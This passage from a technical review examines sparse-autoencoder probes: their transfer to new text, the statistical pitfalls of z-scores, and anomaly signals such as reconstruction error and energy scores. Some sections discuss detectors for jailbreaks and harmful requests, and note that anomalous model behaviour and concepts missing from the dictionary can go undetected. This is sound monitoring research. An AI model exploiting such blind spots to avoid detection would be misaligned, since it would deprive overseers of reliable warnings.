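The shift was also mild. Wang and colleagues caution that the Pile contains arXiv material, so the SAE may have been trained on similar text. The Pile dates from 2020, so it cannot include the later papers, but a physics paper from 2024 still resembles one from 2019. The language model was released in 2026 and may even have been trained on the test papers. Only the probe was clearly tested on papers from outside the period of its training data.

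In another, harder test of individual latents, Wang and colleagues chose one latent for each of five kinds of reasoning, fixed its threshold, and tested it on passages that kept the reasoning but dropped cue words such as "wait". One kind was backtracking, in which someone revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the latents from the two token-level SAEs each detected less than 5%.

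This is good evidence that a single latent can sometimes transfer to new wording. The size of the gap is less informative, because the rewriting removed words that had activated the latents of the two token-level SAEs, which made the test especially hard for them. Wang and colleagues argue that real texts often lack such words too.

### What accompanies successful transfer

The successes and failures differ in how common the concept was in the SAE's training data, how many latents the probe used, and how strong the dense baseline was. No study varied all three, so the following comparison is an interpretation. The studies also did not count how often each concept occurred, so the entries for how common it was are estimates based on the kind of text used.

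| Test | Result for the SAE probe | Concept in the SAE's training text | Latents available to the probe | Dense baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, synthetic to real | ahead | common | all | tree-based and attention probes |
| Toxicity, new language | about level | probably common | all | last token only |
| arXiv field, later years | best of five SAEs | common | all | none |
| Harmful requests, new disguises | behind | probably rare | 2 to 50 | AUROC of 0.999 |
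| Harassment and violence, new language | behind | probably common | about 1,000 | last token only |
| Answerability, new datasets | mixed | unclear | 1 to 5 | unstable between training samples |

There is some experimental evidence that familiarity helps, because fine-tuning DeepMind's SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap between sparse and dense probes. But it isn't enough for the concept to be common, since the latent for living rooms failed in French even though living rooms are common in English web text. It may matter more that the SAE was trained on the concept in the form the probe will be used on, as Goodfire's SAE was trained on Japanese. None of the three successes involved a concept that was clearly rare in the SAE's training text, so they provide little evidence that sparse probes would detect rare side effects.

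The effect of the number of latents is harder to judge. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gave its SAE probe 1,024 latents to make it a strong competitor. But Tillman and Mossing's probes for harassment and violence used about as many and still transferred worse to other languages than dense probes. Gallifant and colleagues give conflicting accounts of their data, writing both that small sets of selected latents consistently lagged behind the full code and that the small sets had the higher average F1.

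If using many latents helps, that undermines the original argument for probes with few inputs. The backtracking latent is the best counterexample, although the comparison was with other SAEs.

The strength of the baseline may explain more than either of the other two factors. DeepMind's dense probe performed so well that an SAE probe could hardly improve on it. In the toxicity study, the dense probe used only the last token, and the arXiv comparison had no dense probe at all. Goodfire used stronger baselines, but the main ones were tree-based classifiers, which are poorly suited to raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found isolated wins among their datasets but no consistent improvement, so some isolated wins are also to be expected.

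Goodfire's task would be good for distinguishing between these explanations, because it has a large shift and labelled real messages. One could train a second SAE without Japanese text, limit the random forest to 16 latents, and add a carefully tuned logistic regression on $h$. Running every combination would show which change removes the SAE probe's advantage.

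## What a z-score says about a probe's confidence

The researchers in these studies could measure how well a probe transferred because they had labels for the new text. Someone who runs a side-effect probe on unlabelled hospital reports has only the probe's scores. An obvious way to decide which scores to trust is to ask how unusual each one is, and a z-score measures this:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

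Here $s$ is the probe's score for one text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores on a reference set, such as 10,000 forum posts. (This $z$ is a single number for a text, not the sparse code of earlier sections.) A high z-score is meant to count as a confident detection, while a text with a z-score near zero is meant to go to a person for review.

Converting a probe's scores to z-scores with one fixed reference set can't make the probe better at separating texts. The conversion subtracts the same mean from every score and divides by the same standard deviation, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. At most, z-scores put different probes on one scale and make a threshold easier to choose.

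### Why an inactive latent looks ordinary

Suppose a "rash" latent takes the value 10 on 1% of the reference texts and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.01 \times 10^2 - 0.1^2} \approx 0.995$$

| Text | Latent value | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a rash, and the latent responds | 10 | 9.95 |
| Doesn't mention a rash | 0 | −0.10 |
| Mentions a rash, but the latent doesn't respond | 0 | −0.10 |
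| Mentions a concept missing from the dictionary, and the "rash" latent is a poor substitute | 0 | −0.10 |

A missing concept has no latent of its own, so a user can only compute the z-score of a substitute latent. Every text on which the substitute is inactive gets the same z-score of −0.10, whether or not the concept is present. Among those texts, the z-score's AUROC for telling missed cases from true negatives is therefore exactly 0.5, and a larger reference set would not change that.

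The review rule is also impractical here, because a person would have to read the 99% of reference texts that have a z-score of −0.10. Most users would probably treat these texts as negative instead. Their error rate would depend on information that the z-score doesn't include. The next table keeps the forum posts as the reference set and assumes that the latent gives no false alarms.

| | Forum posts | Hospital reports |
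|---|---|---|
| Texts that mention a rash | 1.5% | 20% |
| Share of those that activate the latent | two thirds | one tenth |
| z-score when the latent is inactive | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Share of texts with an inactive latent that mention a rash | 0.5% | 18% |

Reading a random sample of the unflagged reports would show the difference. In a sample of 100, about 18 would mention a rash. If none did, the user could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the unflagged reports mention one.

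The value 10 plays no part in these z-scores. If a latent takes a single nonzero value on a fraction $p$ of the reference texts, then

$$z_{\text{active}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad z_{\text{inactive}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The z-score of an active latent therefore depends only on how rarely it is active. A latent active on one text in 10,000 gets a z-score of 100 even if it responds to a formatting error, while one active on half the texts gets a z-score of 1, however accurate it is.

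*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) ranked latents by how much they helped to identify positive and negative film reviews. The top latent was active on 74% of inputs and the third on 5%. If each latent's nonzero values were all equal, their z-scores when active would be 0.6 and 4.3, so a threshold of 3 would discard the top latent and keep the third.

A k-sparse probe has the same problem whenever all its selected latents are inactive, because its score is then just the intercept. If some are active, the scores vary more, but a moderate z-score could come from either a faint mention of a side effect or ordinary medical text that activates a general "medicine" latent.

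Raw values can distinguish between some texts on which a latent is inactive, because a value just below the latent's threshold may still be far above the reference mean. They don't help with a missing concept whose direction is orthogonal to the latent's encoder row.

### Choosing the reference set

The opposite error occurs when a new kind of text raises every score. Suppose a probe for breach of contract has a mean score of 0.2 on web text, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If legal prose raises the score to 0.5 whether or not the text involves a breach, every legal text has a z-score of 3. The scores are unusual for web text, but the style of writing causes them.

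Max pooling can have a similar effect because it tends to give longer texts higher scores. If the token scores of negative texts are independent and standard normal, the highest score averages about 2.5 in a 100-token forum post and about 3.4 in a 2,000-token hospital report. The standard deviation for the posts is about 0.43, so a typical negative report has a z-score of about 2 relative to them.

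One remedy is to recalculate the mean and standard deviation on the new kind of text, which in the legal example moves the typical negative text's z-score from 3 back to about 0. But unless the user has labels to filter them out, the new reference set also contains positives, which raise both the mean and the standard deviation. The table assumes that legal texts about a breach average 0.8, other legal texts average 0.5, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1.

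| Share of legal texts about a breach | New mean | New standard deviation | z-score of a typical positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.503 | 0.104 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.135 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.178 | 1.0 |

The probe separates the two groups equally well in every row. In a collection of contract disputes, though, a typical positive would have an unremarkable z-score. Computing it against a reference set of labelled negatives would keep it at 3, but someone would have to label them.

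Recalculating can also hide a complete failure. If a latent is inactive on every hospital report, its new mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the z-score is undefined. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) avoids this by setting a minimum standard deviation of 0.000001. The inactive latent then gets a z-score of 0 on every report, as though each report were typical, and a single stray value of 0.5 would get a z-score of 500,000. Comparison with the original reference set would at least show that a latent active on 1% of forum posts was never active on the reports.

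Gursoy and Mansard use z-scores to detect images unlike a classifier's training images. They combine three signals with different units, so they first convert each one to a z-score, using its mean and standard deviation over at most 5,000 familiar images. They explicitly assume that these images represent the familiar images the classifier will meet in use. Across different calibration samples, the standard deviation of AUROC was at most 0.0007, so random error in the reference statistics hardly mattered. Using the wrong kind of reference images would be a far more serious problem, and adding more of them wouldn't fix it.

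Standardizing a signal does not necessarily make it strong, either. The combined score was the best of the 16 methods compared at detecting images altered to fool the classifier, with a mean AUROC between 0.62 and 0.72 across four classifiers. But a threshold that caught 95% of the altered images also flagged 71% to 89% of the ordinary ones.

### How rare is a z-score of 3?

Most of a sparse latent's values are exactly zero and the rest may be large, so its z-scores don't follow a normal distribution, though people tend to read them as if they did. In a normal distribution, only 0.135% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of a z-score of 9.95 or higher is about $10^{-23}$. In the "rash" example, 1% of the reference texts have a z-score of 9.95.

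Cantelli's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation:

$$P(z \ge k) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

For $k = 3$, the limit is 10%. A latent that has the same nonzero value on 10% of texts and is zero on the rest reaches it exactly. A z-score of 3 or more could therefore occur on as many as one text in ten, compared with about one in 740 under a normal distribution.

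A user who searches many latents for high z-scores on a puzzling text will also find some that are high by chance. If the dictionary has 16,384 latents with normally distributed values, about $16{,}384 \times 0.00135 \approx 22$ will have z-scores above 3 by chance. With a million latents, about 1,350 will. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the threshold for the smaller dictionary would have to be about 4.5.

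The figure of 22 may be far too low for real latents. If 100 of the 16,384 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on 0.6% of tokens and has a z-score of about 13 when active at its usual value. Most of the 100 latents active on an ordinary token could then exceed 3. Sparsity normally produces high z-scores, so finding dozens of them doesn't indicate that the text is unusual.

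*ConceptGuard* (2025), which uses latents to detect jailbreaks, describes SAE activations as sparse and highly skewed, and tries three kinds of threshold for a high value. Applied to the "rash" latent, they give quite different results:

| Threshold | Result for the "rash" latent | What counts as high |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the reference values | 0 | any positive value |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 3.1 | values above 3.1 |
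| Highest reference value | 10 | nothing, unless a new text exceeds 10 |

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) points out that a threshold of zero is risky because latents often have small stray values. It instead divides each latent's values into two clusters that are as compact as possible and puts the threshold between them. For values of 0, 0.3, 0.4, 9 and 11, the division falls between 0.4 and 9. But because the method always produces two clusters, it can fail on a new kind of text. If a latent's only values there were 0, 0.3 and 0.4, the method would separate 0 from the other two and treat the stray values as real responses.

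#### How reliable are extreme values?

Very high z-scores are often good evidence for a concept, even though a z-score can exaggerate how rare a value is. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied token scores along directions for labelled concepts in texts and images. Most of these directions came from methods other than SAEs. Scores for tokens unrelated to a concept were roughly normally distributed around zero, while scores for tokens that belonged to it had a long tail of high values.

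Even in the best layers, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens. An ordinary score on one token is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, even when the language model has a clear direction for it.

The highest token score was better for detecting a concept anywhere in a text than the average score or the last token's score. With linear classifiers' directions in a Llama model, it gave F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 on three text collections, compared with 0.55, 0.58 and 0.35 for the best alternative. Detection was usually best when the threshold admitted only the top 5% to 10% of scores from tokens that belonged to the concept, because a lower threshold let in too many unrelated tokens.

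SAE latents were an exception. Their detection scores were competitive but changed little when the threshold admitted more of the tail. Goldberg and colleagues think this is because SAE training already removes many weak values. If so, raising the z-score threshold may help less for a latent than for a dense probe.

They also chose their thresholds using labelled examples from each collection, so their results do not show that extreme values stay reliable on unfamiliar text. In the legal example, the prose style alone produces a high score.

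### Shuffled labels and artificial latents

A permutation test does not assume a normal distribution. It shuffles the labels many times and records how large the chosen statistic becomes when the labels are meaningless. The observed result is convincing if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled results. To account for a search through many latents, the test records the largest value across the whole dictionary after each shuffle and compares the largest value under the real labels with these maxima.

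In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used this test on a small Qwen chat model and an SAE with about 32,000 latents. They gave the model 20 open questions, such as what fascinated it, and 20 practical tasks, such as writing a recipe. They compared each latent's average value on 1,633 answers that used words about the mind or philosophy with its average on 1,994 practical answers.

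The largest difference was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/201, or about 0.005, so the test can't measure how much rarer the result is than that.

They used the raw difference because the z-scored version was larger under shuffled labels than under the real ones. Their z-scores measured how far a latent's difference lay from the average difference across all latents, rather than comparing a text with reference texts. Shuffling made the differences smaller, but it also reduced their standard deviation. If that standard deviation was 1.2 with the real labels and 0.03 with shuffled ones, the largest z-scores would be roughly $31.55/1.2 \approx 26$ and $1.43/0.03 \approx 48$. The shuffled labels would appear to give the stronger result because the z-score divides by a very small number.

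The test assumes that every shuffle would be equally likely if the labels had no connection to the latents. That assumption is questionable because the model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Shuffling the labels by whole prompts would be stricter and would probably produce larger differences by chance. The observed difference was 22 times the shuffled average, so it might well exceed those too. Even then, it would show only that some latent distinguishes the two groups of answers, which differ in topic and format as well as in philosophical vocabulary.

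Enkhbayar's sentiment study accounts for the search by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are unrelated to the label. For each latent, the method generates a knockoff, an artificial latent that imitates the original's correlations with the other latents but adds no information about sentiment. It fits one logistic regression to all the latents and knockoffs, then subtracts each knockoff's absolute weight from that of its latent. If a latent is unrelated to the label, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

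With 4,096 training examples and a target of 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 latents. That target allowed at most 11 latents to have a difference as far below zero as the selection threshold was above it.

This guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for latents that are usually zero. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents, which excluded most of the rare ones, and those are the most likely to track an unusual side effect. Enkhbayar describes the latents that weren't selected as noise or accidental correlations, but some may have been useful and either contained information that overlapped with other latents or had an effect too small to detect in this sample.

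### Ranks in place of standard deviations

A conformal p-value compares a new score with the reference scores by rank. With $n$ reference scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where # means "the number of". Suppose the "rash" latent takes the value 10 on 10 of 999 reference texts and 0 on the others. A new text with a value of 10 gets $p = 11/1000 = 0.011$, and one with a value of 12 gets 0.001. If the latent is inactive, $p = 1$. These figures describe the evidence more accurately than z-scores of 9.95 and −0.10, because they make clear that a value of 10 is only a one-in-a-hundred event and that an inactive latent provides no evidence of a rash.

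The method doesn't require a particular distribution, but it assumes that the new text comes from the same distribution as the reference texts. Under that assumption, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. In the legal example, nearly every text would get a very small p-value because the texts aren't web text. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the text differs from the reference set in some way that affects the score, but that difference may have nothing to do with the concept.

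*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that when many texts share a reference set, their p-values depend on one another, because that set determines how every new score turns into a p-value. If the set happens to contain unusually few high scores, all the new p-values will tend to be too small.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this dependence invalidates Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$. It sorts the p-values of $m$ texts, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ texts with the smallest p-values.

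The number of reference texts restricts what the procedure can flag. With 1,000 hospital reports, 999 reference texts and $q = 0.1$, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, but the limit for $k = 1$ is 0.0001, so at least ten reports must have that smallest p-value before the procedure flags any. With 9,999 reference texts, a single extreme report could be enough.

The Benjamini–Hochberg result applies to testing many texts with one score, so it doesn't automatically cover a search through many latents. A simple alternative is to take each text's highest z-score across all latents and compare it with the same maximum for each reference text. This gives one p-value per text and accounts for the search, because the reference maxima come from the same search.

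Ranks can also show how much an inactive latent counts against the concept being present, if the reference set consists of texts known to contain the concept. The user counts how many of these texts score no higher than the new text. In the earlier example, the latent is inactive on a third of the forum posts that mention a rash, so an inactive latent is weak evidence that a new post doesn't mention one. It is inactive on 90% of the hospital reports that mention a rash, so an inactive latent is almost no evidence about a new report. Finding the hospital figure requires hospital reports labelled as mentioning a rash, because using the forum figure instead would be badly misleading.

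### Related tests on unfamiliar inputs

There appears to be no published test of whether z-scores can flag a concept that an SAE's dictionary lacks, so no error rates exist for that use. If a single latent is inactive on both missed cases and true negatives, they get the same z-score, so no experiment is needed to show that z-scores can't separate them. An experiment would be more informative for k-sparse probes and raw values, whose scores can vary even when the probe fails.

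The closest tests use images. In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise medical images from classes that a classifier had not seen in training. For each familiar class, they summed the dictionary directions of the 20 latents with the highest average values. When the classifier assigned a new image to that class, they added a multiple of this sum to the image's activation and measured how much the classifier's score for the class rose. An image from a familiar class should already have the relevant features, so its score should rise less than an unfamiliar image's.

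The right-hand column gives the error rate when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Images | AUROC | Unfamiliar images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 0.796 | 55% |
| Retina scans | 0.937 | 25% |
| Tissue slides | 0.953 | 23% |

On retina scans and tissue slides, this was better than the 12 other methods Chhetri and colleagues tried. On endoscopy images, Mahalanobis distance, which extends the z-score to many correlated measurements, did better, with an AUROC of 0.841 and 41% of unfamiliar images accepted. They suspect that the endoscopy classes had too few training images to produce good class directions.

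They also found unfamiliar images that the classifier confidently assigned to a class even though that class's latents were almost inactive. This inactivity was informative because the classifier's prediction gave a reason to expect the latents to be active. A user who sees only a low score from a side-effect probe has no such reason to expect a higher one.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the whole code instead of a few directions. It compares an image's code with the average code for the predicted class at several layers, and flags the image if the average cosine similarity is too low. This method could detect an unfamiliar image that activates an odd combination of latents, even if each latent's value is ordinary.

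The evidence for language models is less encouraging. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, anomaly detection on the latents of an SAE for Llama 3.1 performed much like Mahalanobis distance on the original activations. EleutherAI called its results discouraging overall because models could behave anomalously in ways that matter in practice without being reliably detected. If a missing concept leaves the SAE's latents unchanged, no measure computed only from those latents can reveal it, although the reconstruction error may.

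## Warning signals from the whole activation

When all the latents a probe uses are inactive, we can't detect a missed case from its score. A warning has to come from information the probe doesn't use, such as the rest of the sparse code, the reconstruction error or the activation itself.

A missing concept can leave every latent unchanged, so the rest of the code may not help. But whatever the reconstruction lacks must be in the error, as gambling was in the toy SAE. Reconstruction error is therefore the obvious candidate for a warning signal, provided that little else raises it.

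### Unfamiliar, wrong or missing

A warning could indicate that a text is unlike the reference texts, that the probe's answer is wrong, or that the text involves a concept for which the dictionary has no latent. These problems often occur together, but each can occur without the others. The table gives examples for a side-effect probe whose dictionary has a "rash" latent but no gambling latent.

| Text and probe output | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong answer? | Missing concept? |
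|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital shorthand for a rash caused by a drug, flagged | yes | no | no |
| Forum post about a "rash decision" to stop the tablets, flagged | no | yes | no |
| Forum post saying the tablets caused a rash and compulsive gambling, flagged | no | no | yes |
| Forum post saying he has been at the casino every night since the new tablets, not flagged | no | yes | yes |

The last row is the dangerous case because the probe misses the side effect and a detector of unfamiliar text is unlikely to flag the post, since every word in it is ordinary on a forum.

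The reverse problem arises when a whole source is new. In the earlier example, the probe missed a rash in 18% of the hospital reports. A perfect detector of unfamiliar text would correctly flag every report, but this wouldn't help anyone find the errors, because missed cases would be no more common among the flagged reports than in a random sample.

Research on image classifiers can reasonably treat the first two problems as one, because a classifier mislabels every image from a class it has no label for. For example, a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" must be wrong about a photograph of a horse. A yes-or-no probe, by contrast, can be right about any text, however unfamiliar.

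### How much reconstruction error is routine?

In real SAEs, many things besides missing concepts raise the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from the Pile. They fitted a linear function to predict the squared length of the error from $h$, then tested it on held-out activations.

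Their headline figure is that over 90% of the error's norm is linearly predictable. In the detailed results, the function explained between 70% and 95% of the variance, depending on the model, layer and SAE. The size of the error therefore depends mostly on regular properties of the activation. Simpler predictors, such as the number of active latents or the length of $h$, did much worse. So did token identity, except in the first few layers, where it predicted the norm better than the activation did.

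They also compared SAEs of different widths. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, so the larger SAEs had high error in mostly the same contexts. If high error mainly marked concepts that a small dictionary lacks, a larger dictionary should have learned many of them, and its errors should have been high on different tokens.

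High error alone therefore doesn't show that a concept is missing, since the text may just be of a kind that SAEs of every tested size reconstruct badly. But the comparison can't rule out missing concepts, because a concept too rare to be in either dictionary would also cause errors on the same tokens in both.

#### What the error contains

The toy SAE shows how missing concepts can produce an error of predictable size. A linear function with weights (0,0,3) gives 9 for rash with gambling, (2,0,3), and 0 for rash alone, (2,0,0), which are exactly the squared errors. The same method works for many missing concepts at once if their directions are nearly orthogonal and each has a roughly constant strength.

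Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of three parts:

$$h - \hat{h} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missing}} w_i y_i + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

Each missing concept has a direction $y_i$ and a strength $w_i$. The dense part is the component of $h$ that no short list of directions can represent. The introduced error comes from the SAE's inaccuracies in representing concepts it has learned.

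To estimate these parts, they fitted a linear map from $h$ to the full error vector. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. In the middle layers, widening the dictionary at a fixed sparsity reduced the predictable part of the error but left the unpredictable part about constant, as one would expect if wider SAEs were learning concepts that narrower ones leave in the predictable part.

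For one Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 16,000 latents, the two parts of the error were roughly equal. If the interpretation is right, missing concepts made up at most about half of the error, and probably less, because some of the dense part is also predictable. Missing concepts would make up an even smaller share in a wider dictionary.

The interpretation depends on how realistic the model is. In simulations built from an SAE's own directions, the estimates of the dense part and the introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise the researchers had added. Simulations with random directions did not behave as the model predicted.

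The researchers also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the unpredictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are modest, so both parts are probably mixed. Still, training a second SAE on the errors of the first could reveal some of the concepts the first lacks, though it would probably miss very rare concepts for the same reason the first did.

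#### One concept among many errors

Suppose the squared error averages 20 per token with a standard deviation of 5, and a missing concept with an orthogonal component of size 3 adds 9 to that error. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the token-level AUROC for detecting the concept is about 0.90.

Over a whole text, the signal nearly disappears. If two tokens in a 400-token letter carry the missing concept, the letter's average error rises by 0.045, which gives an AUROC of about 0.55. Using the letter's highest error instead doesn't solve this, because the highest of 400 ordinary errors would typically be about 35, while a token with the missing concept would typically have an error of 29.

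The direction of the error can be far more informative than its size. If a squared error of 20 is spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, its component along any one direction has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a missing concept's component of 3 would be more than 30 standard deviations. Real errors are not evenly spread, but this example shows why a dense probe could easily detect a concept that barely changes the total error.

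The user normally needs labelled examples of the concept to find the direction, and those examples could train a dense probe on $h$ directly. Error size requires no such labels, but it combines the concept's contribution with everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Text length also affects average reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. A 2,000-token hospital report may therefore have a higher average error than a 100-token forum post even if the dictionary covers both equally well. Comparing tokens at similar positions would reduce this bias.

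### The energy score

Adding information from the code might give a better warning than reconstruction error alone. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the activation (written $h$ above), $z$ is its sparse code, and $D$ is the matrix of dictionary directions, so $Dz$ is the reconstruction. The constant $s$ is the median squared reconstruction error on the SAE's training set, measured after training. In the second term, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which that latent is active.

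The logarithm gives rare latents large positive weights. A latent active on half the examples has a weight of zero, and a more common one has a negative weight. For example, suppose $s = 4$ and a token about a rash has a squared error of 6 and three active latents:

| Part of the score | Calculation (natural logarithm) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 6 / 4 | 1.5 |
| "Medicine" latent, value 2, active on 10% of examples | 2 × log 9 | 4.4 |
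| "Rash" latent, value 3, active on 0.1% | 3 × log 999 | 20.7 |
| "Ordinary prose" latent, value 2, active on 90% | 2 × log(1/9) | −4.4 |
| Total | | 22.2 |

Adding the missing gambling concept, with an orthogonal component of size 3, leaves the code unchanged but raises the squared error from 6 to 15, so the score rises by $9/4 = 2.25$, to about 24.5. Increasing the "rash" latent's value from 3 to about 3.3 would raise the score by the same amount. In this example, the score is much more sensitive to a rare concept that the dictionary contains than to one it lacks.

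Suresh and colleagues use only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, because a TopK SAE would hide any increase in the number of active latents.

#### Typos, poems and Shakespeare

For their main test, which was carefully controlled, they trained a 25-million-parameter language model only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The model read the stories one character at a time. They then added typos to other stories from the collection by swapping letters, replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or changing capitals. The training stories contained essentially no typos, so the altered stories were clearly unfamiliar to both the language model and the SAE.

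The SAE's response grew with the number of typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more latents were active at layer 6 than on the clean text. The next table gives the AUROC for separating altered stories from clean ones using the energy score and two established signals, entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and Mahalanobis distance.

| Signal | 20% of words have a typo | 80% of words have a typo |
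|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score outperformed the other scores, particularly entropy. At the 80% rate, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean accepted 97.7% of clean samples and flagged 99.8% of altered ones. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduced the share of altered samples flagged to 88.6%. The best threshold depends on the kind and strength of the shift, which a user may not know in advance.

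The average scores also show how many different things can raise the energy:

| Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| Clean stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Misspelled children's stories scored higher than modern poems. A misspelled post about an ordinary rash could therefore score higher than a carefully written post about a side effect that the dictionary lacks. The scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more for Llama 3.1 8B, which had probably seen many typos in training.

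Typos also made Llama, the larger model, less accurate on MMLU exam questions. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos, and more latents became active as typos increased. These are averages over many questions, so they don't establish that a high score identifies which questions the model gets wrong.

A test closer to individual failures used the number of extra active latents to distinguish jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama from prompts that it refused, with 67.8% accuracy. This is some evidence that unusual codes accompany bad behaviour by the language model, but it doesn't show when a concept probe is wrong.

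The score may be more useful for deciding what to add to training. When Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on stories with typos, training on the highest-scoring tenth gave a final loss about 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring tenth. Choosing by Mahalanobis distance gave a gain of about 1.6%. Someone who can label only a limited number of examples could try a similar approach for a probe, though the experiment retrained the language model, not a probe.

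### Changes in the code from layer to layer

A text can also be unusual because its latents appear in an unusual combination. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, model how the sparse code changes as a text passes through the language model. Their method is meant to keep a specialised assistant, such as one for banking, from answering requests outside its subject, and it learns only from texts within that subject.

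For each layer, they average the latent values over the text, remove latents that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten largest. They then count how often latent $i$ at one layer is followed by latent $j$ at the next:

$$p_\ell(j \mid i) = \frac{C_\ell(i,j) + \alpha}{N_\ell(i) + \alpha M}$$

$C_\ell(i,j)$ is the number of in-scope texts with that pair, $N_\ell(i)$ is the total count of pairs that begin with $i$, and $M$ is the number of latents in the dictionary. The small constant $\alpha$ prevents unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. A text's anomaly score is the average of $-\log p_\ell(j \mid i)$ over all its pairs of latents in adjacent layers.

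Suppose a "medicine" latent is among the top ten in 100 training texts, and a "skin" latent follows it in 80 of them. Each text contributes ten pairs that begin with "medicine", so $N = 1{,}000$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 16,384 latents, the "medicine", "skin" pair adds $-\log(81/17{,}384) \approx 5.4$ to the average. A pair that never occurred in training adds about 9.8.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared this method with a likelihood ratio, which uses the text's probabilities under the original language model and under a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B.

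| In-scope text | Out-of-scope text | Layer transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews from IMDB | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| Newsgroup posts | Short texts from RTE, a reasoning test | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| One AG News topic | The other three topics | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Five kinds of request from SNIPS | Two other kinds | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 150 kinds of request from CLINC150 | Other requests | 0.739 | 0.866 |

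The likelihood ratio was better at detecting out-of-scope text when that text came from a different collection. The transitions were better on AG News, where articles on different topics have a similar style, so modelling the codes captured information that the likelihood ratio missed.

Looking at more than one layer also helped. A simpler version that checked only whether each latent had occurred in the in-scope texts had a mean AUROC of 0.845. Checking pairs of latents across adjacent layers raised it to 0.916, and checking triples gave 0.913. More complicated sequence models did no better than counting pairs.

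#### When the latents are too broad

CLINC150 is the closest this study comes to testing missing concepts. Its 150 categories are very specific, and Shaheen and Mendelson think the latents are too broad to distinguish them. If a dictionary has a latent for payments but none for disputed payments, requests about ordinary and disputed payments may produce nearly the same sequence of codes. A dispute would then look familiar to an assistant meant only for ordinary payments.

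A concept missing from the dictionary can therefore weaken both a probe and a detector built on sparse codes. The detector would give no warning when the dictionary lacks the necessary distinction.

Shaheen and Mendelson did not test this explanation by changing the dictionary. With Gemma 2 9B, whose SAEs also had about 16,000 latents, the CLINC150 score rose to 0.836, so dictionary size can't be the only cause. The likelihood ratio also did worse on CLINC150 than on most of the other sets, which suggests the task is hard even without an SAE.

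A low anomaly score can be reasonable even when it counts as a miss. When the detector had learned only business news, some of the technology articles with the lowest scores were about company profits, such as one on Intel's earnings. The dataset labeled these articles as technology, so they counted as out of scope even though they were largely about business.

### Distance from safe text

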